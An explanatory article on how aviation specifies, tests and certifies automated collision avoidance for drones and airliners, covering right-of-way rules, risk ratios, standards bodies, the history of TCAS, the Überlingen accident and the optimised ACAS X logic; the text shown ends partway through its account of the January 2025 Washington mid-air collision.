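# Certifying detect and avoid for drones: how aviation specifies and tests autonomous collision avoidance

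## How aircraft avoid each other and who sets the rules

Detect and avoid (DAA) means keeping a drone clear of other aircraft when there is no pilot on board to look out for them. It covers sensing the traffic, alerting the operator or the drone's own software, and manoeuvring out of the way. Drones need it most when they fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the drone. Companies want to fly this way for package delivery, farming and surveying, as do public safety agencies for their own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, expected more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Small drones share the air below 500 feet with helicopters, crop dusters, gliders and light aeroplanes.

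Crewed aviation relies largely on pilots looking out of the window and controllers talking to them to prevent collisions. Giving any of that work to a machine requires a specification of what the machine must do that is precise enough to test. Much of the difficulty arises because pilots and controllers never had to meet a standard of that kind.

### Three layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, uses the term conflict management for everything that limits the risk of collision, and divides it into three layers. The first, strategic conflict management, happens mostly before take-off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of assigning odd altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even ones to westbound aircraft, so that two aircraft cruising in opposite directions should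 not meet at the same height. Drones have their own version, unmanned aircraft system (UAS) traffic management, or UTM, a set of networked services through which operators share flight plans and keep drones apart.

Separation provision means keeping aircraft in flight at least some minimum distance apart. Under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally follow, a controller on the ground watches radar, issues instructions and is responsible for keeping aircraft apart by numerical minimum distances. Under visual flight rules, pilots mostly keep their distance themselves, by eye. In a NASA study, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains under either process. Aviation accepts that risk, so anyone who wants a machine to be "as safe as" the present arrangement has no figure to match.

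Collision avoidance is the last layer, and acts in roughly the final minute before a possible collision. Airliners carry collision avoidance equipment that tracks nearby aircraft. If one becomes a threat, the equipment gives the crew a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre, such as a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. Engineers use "ownship" for the aircraft carrying the equipment and "intruder" for the aircraft it must avoid.

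ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that collision avoidance is kept apart from ordinary separation because it has to work when separation has failed, so it must not depend on the equipment that provided the separation. ICAO also ruled out counting collision avoidance equipment towards the level of safety that separation has to reach, for instance to justify flying aircraft closer together. The two layers still have to be compatible, so in practice correctly separated aircraft should not set off each other's alarms.

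DAA for drones covers both separation and collision avoidance. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes two functions. The remain-well-clear function alerts and guides the remote pilot early enough to keep a proper distance, and the collision avoidance function is for when everything else has failed. A remote pilot on an instrument flight who gets a remain-well-clear alert coordinates with air traffic control, while a pilot who is not in contact with a controller may manoeuvre at their own discretion. Both functions work at close range. Wing and colleagues note that current DAA systems look only a short time ahead and have no information about where the intruder intends to go, which leaves a wide gap between DAA and UTM's advance planning. Controllers fill that gap manually for flights under instrument rules.

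### The duty to see and avoid

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.113 (section 91.113 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations) governs how pilots avoid each other by eye. eCFR's *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules*, current to July 2026, requires each person operating an aircraft to keep watch, when the weather permits, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft", under both instrument and visual flight rules. The section also sets out who gives way. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others. A balloon has priority over all other categories of aircraft, and a glider has priority over powered aircraft. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the other's right has priority. Pilots meeting head-on both turn right. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear".

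The regulation gives no distance for "well clear". Wing and colleagues describe it as the pilots' subjective assessment, so two competent pilots could disagree about the same pass with nothing in the text to settle it. Human pilots have flown under this rule for decades, but collisions still happen. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions in US general aviation, meaning private and other non-airline flying, at about one in every 4 million flight hours, compared with about one in 650 million for jet transports worldwide. They name frequent reliance on see and avoid as one cause of the difference, along with dense traffic near airports and the fact that few small cockpits have collision avoidance equipment.

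A drone flying BVLOS cannot meet the rule's requirement to see other aircraft, because nobody is on board and the remote pilot is too far away. RTCA, a US standards body, gives this as its reason for standardising DAA in *Operational Services and Environment Definition (OSED) for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023), which says aviation needs an acceptable alternative to a pilot looking out of a cockpit window. A sensor can replace the pilot's eyes, but staying "well clear" is harder to automate because software needs a numerical definition of a comfortable distance, which standards committees later supplied for large drones. *Benchmarking the Processing of Aircraft Tracks with Triples Mode and Self-Scheduling* (Weinert, Brittain and colleagues, 2021) lists six provisions of the US general flight rules that bear on a DAA system, including the see-and-avoid rule, 91.113(b).

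Small drones, those under 55 pounds, mostly fly under a separate set of rules, Part 107. They must yield to all other aircraft. eCFR's *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* uses the same undefined phrase, forbidding a small drone to pass over, under or ahead of another aircraft "unless well clear". Part 107 also requires the operator to keep the drone in sight. An operator who wants to fly beyond that range must ask the FAA for a waiver and explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers, GAO found. A general rule to replace them is still under review, and in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) the FAA asked for more comments on its proposal to change right-of-way rules, including 91.113.

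### Aircraft that announce themselves and aircraft that do not

What a drone can detect depends heavily on what the other aircraft transmits. Many crewed aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies with the aircraft's identity and altitude when a ground radar or another aircraft interrogates it. The interrogator calculates the range from the time the reply takes to arrive and estimates the direction from the signal. Katz and colleagues caution that the direction is hard to estimate well and that the reported altitude is rounded.

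ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast) works without interrogation. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its satellite-derived position, its altitude and its velocity at least once a second, whereas radar sweeps every 5 to 12 seconds, according to GAO. Anyone in range with a receiver (ADS-B In) can pick up the signal. A drone can carry the receiver, or its operator can set one up on the ground. But FAA rules prohibit or restrict ADS-B Out on many drones, partly because large numbers of drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on. A drone's operator can therefore track a helicopter by ADS-B, but the helicopter's pilot usually gets no ADS-B signal from the drone.

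Aircraft that announce their position electronically are cooperative, and aircraft that do not are non-cooperative. Flying without ADS-B Out is often legal. The US requirement does not cover aircraft built without an electrical system, such as many gliders and balloons, or aircraft that stay low and outside the airspace where ADS-B is compulsory, such as crop dusters and some helicopters. The FAA may also authorise sensitive military, intelligence and police flights to stop broadcasting. Several of these types of aircraft work at the heights where small drones fly.

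To detect a non-cooperative aircraft, a drone operator needs a sensor that does not rely on radio transmissions from that aircraft, such as a camera, radar, or a microphone that picks up engine and propeller sounds. GAO found that the FAA had approved each of these for at least one operator, but that most waivers relied on ADS-B In. General aviation representatives told GAO that combining ADS-B with one of the other sensors would be safest. Some interviewees objected that extra equipment adds weight, which also affects safety.

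The definition of a non-cooperative aircraft is not quite fixed. Under the FAA's proposed rule, an aircraft would be non-cooperative if it were not actively broadcasting its location through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device. The FAA calls being detectable in this way "electronic conspicuity". An aircraft with only an ordinary transponder would count as non-cooperative, even though a system that interrogates transponders could find it.

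### Near misses and the risk ratio

Engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rather than actual mid-air collisions, which are too rare and depend too much on the exact shapes of the aircraft to be a convenient measure. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Aircraft that pass 300 feet apart horizontally but 150 feet apart vertically have not had an NMAC.

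The definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. It is also conservative. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a collision. The dimensions are based on the typical sizes of crewed aircraft, and some researchers have proposed a smaller volume for small drones.

The usual score for a collision avoidance system is its risk ratio:

risk ratio = (probability of an NMAC with the system) ÷ (probability of an NMAC without it)

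Both probabilities refer to the same set of encounters. Suppose a simulated set produces 20,000 NMACs without the system and 2,500 when one aircraft in each encounter carries it. The risk ratio is 2,500 ÷ 20,000 = 0.125, so the system has removed seven-eighths of the risk. A ratio of 1 would mean that the system made no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that it increased the risk. Even a ratio below 1 can hide some harm, because the 2,500 NMACs may include encounters that would have ended safely without the system. Analysts usually estimate the two probabilities by simulating many encounters drawn from statistical models of real traffic.

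A risk ratio is a relative measure, so it does not show how many collisions occur per flight hour. A drone with a ratio of 0.125 in crowded air may be more dangerous than one with a ratio of 0.5 in empty air. Wing and colleagues suggest an absolute target as an alternative, such as a maximum number of NMACs per flight hour, and note that earlier work on DAA and on airliner equipment used the relative measure. The ratio also does not compare the system with an attentive pilot looking out the window, unless the simulation includes a model of that pilot.

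### From a standard to approved equipment

Numbers like these enter aviation through a chain of documents from several organisations. The technical work starts in two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers, and they decide by consensus. For a type of avionics, they usually produce a minimum operational performance standard (MOPS), which sets out what the equipment is for, where it will operate, how well it must perform and how to test it. RTCA and EUROCAE typically publish these documents jointly, so that equipment works the same way on both sides of the Atlantic.

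RTCA is independent of the US government, although it used to act as a federal advisory committee. In the minutes of a March meeting, RTCA (2026) recorded that it has no obligation to respond to recommendations from US accident investigators, but promised to respond anyway. Its standards are not binding by themselves. Similarly, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Detect and Avoid (Traffic)* (2022) recommends compliance as "one means of assuring" that a system will do its job.

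A standard gains regulatory force when an authority adopts it. The FAA does this mainly through a technical standard order (TSO), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) through a European equivalent. Either order may add to the committee's text or delete parts of it. Adoption is not automatic, and the FAA's September 2024 status list marked some RTCA documents for a TSO or an advisory circular and others as documents the agency would not reference (FAA, 2024). The FAA had no plans to revise its DAA order for a forthcoming edition of the DAA standard, though manufacturers could still propose using that edition to show compliance in their own projects.

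Adoption can also be slow. RTCA completed its standard for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for larger drones, in December 2020. The FAA adopted it in TSO-C211a, an order signed in February 2026 (FAA, 2026). The same order adopted an update to the general DAA standard dated March 2025, less than a year earlier.

A manufacturer can then apply for a TSO authorisation, which approves the equipment's design and production but not its use in flight. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, installation needs a separate approval, for which the applicant must show that the equipment meets the airworthiness requirements of a particular aircraft model. For collision avoidance equipment, this approval is a type certificate or a supplement to one.

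Under the operating rules for airliners, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once its crew reports that it is responding to an advisory. Without these rules, a crew could receive conflicting orders and not know which to follow, even with well-built equipment. ICAO's international standards keep these arrangements broadly consistent between countries.

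The FAA considers requests for BVLOS waivers case by case. On one of its forms, *Criteria for Making Determinations for Detect and Avoid* (2025), operators describe the planned operation and give the make, model and description of each component of the DAA system. They send the completed form to an e-mail address for waivers of 91.113.

### Four forms of specification

A behavioural specification states what a system must do, in a form that someone can check against the system's behaviour. The documents above contain more than one kind. Section 91.113 is a rule in words, meaning an instruction in ordinary language that people apply to each case using their judgement.

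A standard can instead specify the algorithm itself. The MOPS for TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry today, includes the decision logic as pseudocode, and the MOPS for its successor, ACAS X, gives its logic in the programming language Julia. Manufacturers then have to reproduce the algorithm's behaviour.

A limit on measured outcomes sets a required result, such as a maximum risk ratio over a stated set of encounters, and leaves the design open. ASTM International, another standards body, took this approach in its standard for smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft. The current edition is *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). According to ASTM, the 2023 edition prescribed no particular architecture and set safety performance thresholds that any DAA system had to meet.

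A logical property is a statement about every case within a defined range, which engineers try to prove instead of testing a sample of cases. It typically has the form "for every input in set *X*, the output lies in set *Y*". One example from Katz and colleagues is that a neural network that chooses advisories always recommends an upward one when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below.

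## From hand-written rules to optimised logic: TCAS and ACAS X, 1978 to 2026

Collision avoidance equipment became compulsory on US airliners after two accidents in California. On 25 September 1978 an airliner and a Cessna 172 collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. In 1986 a DC-9 and a single-engine Piper collided over Cerritos, killing 82. Human error and the limits of see and avoid contributed to both accidents. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), these two collisions in particular convinced Congress that aircraft needed another layer of protection on board, independent of controllers and of pilots' eyesight.

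Engineers had been working on such a system since two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs bounced radar pulses off the intruder, which gave a poor estimate of its altitude. In 1974 the FAA settled on interrogating the transponders that most aircraft already carried. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) traces how this design grew into the system of that name, known as TCAS. Between 1967 and 1987 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent the FAA 116 recommendations on mid-air collisions, including 11 for collision avoidance equipment on aeroplanes, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS on large airliners by a deadline it later moved to the end of 1993. ICAO made the equipment compulsory worldwide in 2003 for turbine aircraft with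 more than 30 passenger seats, and in 2005 for those with more than 19.

### How TCAS selects a manoeuvre

TCAS interrogates the aircraft around it about once a second and estimates their range, bearing and altitude. It then projects both flight paths forward at their current velocities, and calculates the time to closest approach and how far apart the aircraft will be at that point. If both values fall below certain thresholds, it alerts the crew. A traffic advisory usually comes first, 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. It announces "traffic, traffic" and highlights a symbol on a display to get the pilots looking for the other aircraft. If the situation worsens, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

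To produce a resolution advisory, the logic first selects a direction, up or down, and then a strength. It makes both choices by simulating standard manoeuvres. Each simulation assumes that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft reaches the target rate, while the intruder continues in a straight line.

Suppose that both aircraft are flying level, the intruder is 200 feet above, and closest approach is 25 seconds away. The pilot's delay uses up 5 seconds. Getting to 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, takes about 3 seconds and covers about 40 feet. The remaining 17 seconds or so cover another 420 feet. So the ownship can move about 460 feet in either direction before the aircraft pass:

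- descending gives 200 + 460 = 660 feet of separation;
- climbing takes the ownship up through the intruder's altitude and gives 460 − 200 = 260 feet.

The logic therefore selects down, then chooses the weakest downward advisory that gives at least 400 feet of separation, the minimum in this example. "Do not climb" would leave the aircraft only 200 feet apart, while a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would give 660 feet. A descent at 2,500 feet per minute would give over 900 feet but disturb the flight more than necessary, so the system instructs the crew to descend at 1,500. If the intruder had been 450 feet above, "do not climb" would have been enough.

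TCAS never tells a pilot to turn, because its estimate of bearing is too rough to show whether left or right is safer. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages over the transponder link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address has to switch to the opposite direction.

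The full logic is more complicated than this simple outline. The standard contains many more rules for handling noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once, and for deciding when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Kochenderfer and his co-authors reproduce a fragment that compares a predicted vertical miss distance with a threshold and sets or clears a flag. The whole specification is built from pieces of about that size.

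### What it achieved, and what it took for granted

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) reports an estimate, from modelling and simulation, that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both carry it and both crews respond. By these estimates, TCAS meets ICAO's targets for equipment of this kind, which the paper gives as 0.18 against an intruder without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against an intruder with one.

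TCAS reduces collision risk much less when one of the two crews does not respond. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that developed the surveillance half of TCAS, recorded how crews around Boston responded between June 2005 and January 2006. When TCAS issued a climb advisory, only 13% responded as the templates specify, within 5 seconds and at 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63% went the right way but more slowly or more gently, and 24% went the wrong way, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. In the laboratory's simulations of European traffic, the risk ratio was about 0.02 when both pilots followed their advisories and 0.23 when one did not respond. Because the logic was the same in both cases, finding this difference requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the equipment, the pilots and both aircraft together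 over time.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Russian Tu-154 airliner were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued advisories for the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the 757 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then strengthened its advisories to "increase climb" on the Tu-154 and "increase descent" on the 757. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

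An advisory system can't do much for a crew that does the opposite of what it advises, as the Tu-154's crew did, but the 757's crew followed TCAS and died anyway. Kuchar and Drumm therefore ask why TCAS did not reverse its advisories once the situation was plainly getting worse. If it had told the 757 to climb and the Tu-154 to descend, both crews would presumably have complied, the Russians because they were already descending.

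The version of TCAS then in service would reverse an advisory only if four conditions held together:

- the aircraft triggering the reversal had the lower transponder address;
- its templates predicted too little separation under the present advisory;
- its templates predicted enough separation under the opposite advisory;
- the two aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Tu-154 had the lower address, so its unit determined whether to reverse the advisories. That unit projected the climb it had advised, although the aircraft was actually descending, and until the last few seconds the projected climb cleared the 757 comfortably. Giving the 757 the lower address would probably not have helped. Its unit would have predicted the collision correctly, but the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout the encounter, so the separation condition would have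 blocked the reversal.

These rules had sensible reasons behind them. The 100-foot condition, for instance, was meant to stop reversals just as two aircraft cross in altitude, when a late change of direction may cause a collision. But the rules relied on an assumption about pilots that was false in this encounter.

Überlingen was one of ten events that researchers found in European records in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, TCAS did not reverse its advisories, and the result was a collision or a near miss. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and would lead to a collision about once every four years. It proposed that TCAS compare the aircraft's recent vertical motion with the advisory and stop assuming compliance in its projections when the two did not match. The proposal also dropped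 the 100-foot condition.

Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters like Überlingen with the old rules and the new ones. Among encounters where the change made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92%, and in 22% it turned a near mid-air collision into a miss. In 2%, it created a near mid-air collision that the old rules would have avoided. The change was worthwhile, and its results are typical of editing one rule in a large set. Most encounters improve, but a few get worse, and nobody can tell which without simulating them all.

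### Why the rules were hard to change

More generally, Katz and colleagues write that changing any rule or threshold in TCAS can have far-reaching, hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and the alert rate. For example, if engineers raise the time threshold to give pilots more warning, the straight-line projection has to reach further ahead, where it is less accurate. More alerts then go off for aircraft that would have passed safely. The logic also has to choose a direction using poorer information, so more of its advisories need reversing later. Pilots who get many unnecessary alerts may come to distrust the real ones, which would undo some of the benefit of the longer warning.

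Version 7.1 of TCAS, which improved the reversal logic, contained only a few changes. It still took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

The Boston monitoring recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in about 190 days, or one for every 116 flight hours, roughly ten times the typical rate around European airports. US controllers often let pilots keep their own distance by eye in good weather, and aircraft then pass each other safely at distances that TCAS treats as dangerous. Across the United States, about half of all TCAS alerts occurred when two aircraft were passing normally, with 500 feet between them vertically. Some operators switched off resolution advisories for approaches to closely spaced parallel runways because the alerts kept interfering.

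TCAS also worked poorly on drones. It detects only aircraft with working transponders, and its templates were designed for a pilot on board who reacts within seconds. Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large military drone, with a delay between the advisory and the remote pilot's response. The risk ratio rose sharply once the delay passed 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With long enough delays, a collision was more likely with TCAS than without it.

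### Writing down the problem instead of the answer

The FAA began formal research on a replacement for TCAS, called ACAS X, in 2009. TCAS's designers had written rules and then simulated them to see how well they worked. The ACAS X team first specified what might happen in an encounter and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer then worked out the best response to every situation.

The team modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The model has four parts.

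**States.** A state describes the encounter at one moment. For vertical advisories, it consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the current advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (τ). A vertical advisory does not affect horizontal motion, so τ alone can represent that motion. This keeps the table manageable, though the number of states may still reach 10 million.

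The possible **actions** are to issue one of the available advisories or to issue none. ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners, uses the same advisories as TCAS.

For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. The intruder's acceleration is random, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The pilot's response delay is also random, so the model covers a range of pilots, whereas TCAS assumes one standard pilot. The delay follows a geometric distribution, which means that a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each successive second.

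A near mid-air collision carries a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory each carries a small one.

The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost from now to the end of the encounter. If *C(s, a)* is the immediate cost of action *a* in state *s*, and *T(s, a, s′)* is the probability that *s′* comes next, the total *Q* satisfies

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Q(s′, a′)

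where the sum runs over all next states *s′* and the minimum over all next actions *a′*. In words, the cost of doing something now is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, provided that every later choice is the best one available. (Aeronautical papers often write this with rewards instead of costs, and then it has a maximum in it.)

Each value in the equation depends on later values, so dynamic programming, the method that solves it, starts at the end. At τ = 0 there is nothing left to decide, so the cost of each state is known. It is large for a collision and zero otherwise. The computer uses those costs to find the best action with one step left, then uses the results to do the same with two steps left, and so on. Kochenderfer and his co-authors report that the number of possible trajectories exceeds the number of particles in the universe, but that the backward calculation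 covers them all in about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. The output is the logic table, which holds a number for every advisory in every state and took up about 300 megabytes in the 2012 version.

### A toy version

A much smaller problem shows how the costs affect the result. The relative altitude is a whole number, and an altitude of 0 at the end is a collision, which has a cost of 1. At each step, the system can issue no advisory or a "climb" advisory. With no advisory, the altitude stays the same with probability 1/2 and moves up or down by one with probability 1/4 each. With "climb", it rises by one with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays the same, and the advisory adds an alert cost.

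With one step left, the expected costs are as follows.

| Relative altitude | No advisory | Climb, alert cost 0.05 | Climb, alert cost 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At 0 and +1, climbing is best under either alert cost. At −1, climbing would most likely carry the ownship into the intruder.

Now go back a step, to altitude 0 with two steps left. With an alert cost of 0.05:

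- no advisory: ½ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.05 + ¼ × 0.25 = 0.225
- climb: 0.05 + ¾ × 0.05 + ¼ × 0.30 = 0.1625

Climbing at once is best. With an alert cost of 0.15:

- no advisory: ½ × 0.40 + ¼ × 0.15 + ¼ × 0.25 = 0.30
- climb: 0.15 + ¾ × 0.15 + ¼ × 0.40 = 0.3625

Now it is best to wait a step and see where the aircraft go. The switch comes at an alert cost of exactly 0.10.

Climbing at both steps leads to a collision only if the climb fails twice, which has a probability of 1/16. Waiting first leads to a collision with probability 3/16. With no system the probability is 6/16, so the risk ratio is about 0.17 with the low alert cost and 0.5 with the high one. Only the chosen alert cost differs between the two cases; the aircraft, the pilot and the method of calculation are the same. "Avoid collisions without alerting unnecessarily" describes both policies equally well. The cost numbers are therefore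 part of the specification, because a reviewer could not predict the system's behaviour without them.

When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the full-scale logic may also wait a few seconds before issuing an advisory, until it becomes clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. Committing early to the wrong direction means a reversal later, which the optimisation penalises heavily. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. In other situations, the optimised logic advises a climb even though the ownship is below the intruder, because the ownship is already climbing fast and has no time left to descend and pass underneath.

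### Using the table in flight

The calculation assumes that the state is known exactly, but in flight it never is, because altitude reports are rounded and bearings are noisy. ACAS X's tracking software therefore passes on a set of possible states, each with a probability, whereas TCAS passes on a single best estimate. ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory in each state, interpolating between table entries. It then averages the costs, weighted by probability, and selects the advisory with the lowest average.

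Suppose the toy model has one step remaining, an alert cost of 0.05, and a relative altitude that is 0 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. A system that used only the most likely state would assume 0, where climbing is clearly right. But the weighted average cost is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40 for no advisory and 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.50 for climbing. No advisory is therefore better, because a climb from −1 would be so dangerous.

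Some requirements do not fit into the table, so ACAS X adds them in flight as extra costs on particular advisories. Near the ground, for example, an extra cost suppresses advisories to descend. These online costs are hand-written rules in another form, but ACAS X weighs them together with the costs from the table and can override a rule with a moderate cost when the alternative is worse.

ACAS X also uses online costs to coordinate advisories between aircraft. It follows the same scheme as TCAS, since aircraft carrying the two systems will share airspace for many years. The aircraft with the lower transponder address is the leader. It selects its advisory first and sends the other aircraft, the follower, a message such as "do not climb". The follower then assigns a very large cost to every climbing advisory and selects the best of what remains. Katz and colleagues concede that this is worse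 in principle than having both aircraft pool their measurements and pick the best pair of manoeuvres. But it is simpler and needs less communication, and pooling becomes difficult when the measurements are highly uncertain. Turns complicate coordination, because two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, issues horizontal advisories and has a separate table to choose which message to send.

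When there are several intruders, TCAS finds an advisory for each and reconciles them with more rules. ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately, takes the highest cost of each advisory across all the intruders, and selects the advisory for which this figure is lowest. For example, suppose the costs are 0.9 to climb, 0.1 to descend and 0.5 to do nothing for an intruder above, and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 for another below. The highest costs are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the ownship holds its course between them. The method is cautious and quick, but it is an approximation because each set of costs is calculated for only two aircraft.

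### Fifteen months of tuning

The costs are part of the specification, but reasoning alone could not establish how heavily to penalise a reversal. Holland and colleagues describe how the team set the costs for ACAS Xa through repeated testing. The team chose a set of costs, computed the table, tested it on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones, looked at what went wrong, then changed the costs and repeated the process. After nine rounds over fifteen months, they had a version for a trial flight.

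The first version was much safer than TCAS by its risk ratio, but no airline would have accepted it. It produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also sent aircraft through each other's altitude 54% more often than TCAS did. The optimiser had worked correctly, but the penalties the team had given it discouraged a single reversal without reflecting how useless a tenth would be.

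So the team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The infinite penalty is in effect a prohibition, like the many in TCAS, and the team added it by hand after seeing a bad encounter. Other fixes were less strict. Early versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend, so the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates.

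By the ninth round, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48% over US encounters, against 3.60% for TCAS. It issued 59% fewer alerts and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. Reversals had fallen by about two-thirds and altitude crossings by about half. ACAS X did worse on only one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, because it tends to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it if necessary. It still caused some near mid-air collisions in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely, but half as many as TCAS.

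These simulation results come from the organisation that designed the system, though the standards committee also discusses independent evaluations. The comparison with TCAS is sound because both systems were tested on identical encounters with the same models of noise and pilot response. Simulation left some issues unresolved, and later test flights led to further adjustments.

The 2012 results had already shown a limit to tuning. At that stage ACAS X gave 38% more advisories than TCAS to aircraft on parallel approaches, though it did better nearly everywhere else. This happened because the model behind the table did not represent parallel approaches explicitly. It treated an aircraft lining up with the neighbouring runway as one that might accelerate in any direction at any moment. The team eventually dealt with this by adding a separate table, ACAS Xo, that a crew can apply to one chosen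 aircraft during such an approach.

The choice of costs also depends on whose preferences they should reflect. Pilots want few surprises, controllers want aircraft to stay where they put them, and regulators want a low risk ratio. Katz and colleagues mention techniques for inferring the balance these groups would accept from their answers to simple questions, which implies that engineers can't determine that balance on technical grounds alone.

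### Approved, but hard to find on an aircraft

RTCA completed DO-385, the standard for ACAS Xa, in 2018 and has since revised it as DO-385A. Its Julia code fixes the logic for every manufacturer, as the TCAS pseudocode did, but manufacturers now receive a finished table. Looking up costs in a table is easier than translating pages of rules into software, and an update to the logic can be just a new table. The judgement moved to an earlier stage, when the committee discussed the performance results and approved the design.

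The FAA adopted the standard in TSO-C219, which took effect on 28 February 2020. The order also covers equipment that fails without alerting the crew. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Brazil. Neither crew received a warning, because the Embraer's transponder and TCAS were not operating and its crew had not noticed. In the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) explains that some applicants had been classing an unannounced loss of TCAS as a minor failure or as one with no effect on safety. TSO-C219 classes a missing or incorrect resolution advisory as hazardous, requires the software behind it to meet aviation's second-strictest assurance level, and classes a false advisory as major.

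Airlines have been slow to adopt ACAS Xa, and TCAS remains the system that the law requires and airliners carry. In September 2023, more than three years after the order took effect, Maggard reported that the FAA had received no applications and granted no approvals under it. The FAA had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022, and US operating rules allowed either system. European rules still required TCAS version 7.1, which excluded ACAS Xa, although both authorities were working on a harmonised revision of the order, TSO-C219a. As late as January 2026, the NTSB noted that no ACAS Xa hardware was available for the CRJ, a common family of regional jets.

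### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet, was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet transport in nine years.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, shows that the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS blocks all resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground.

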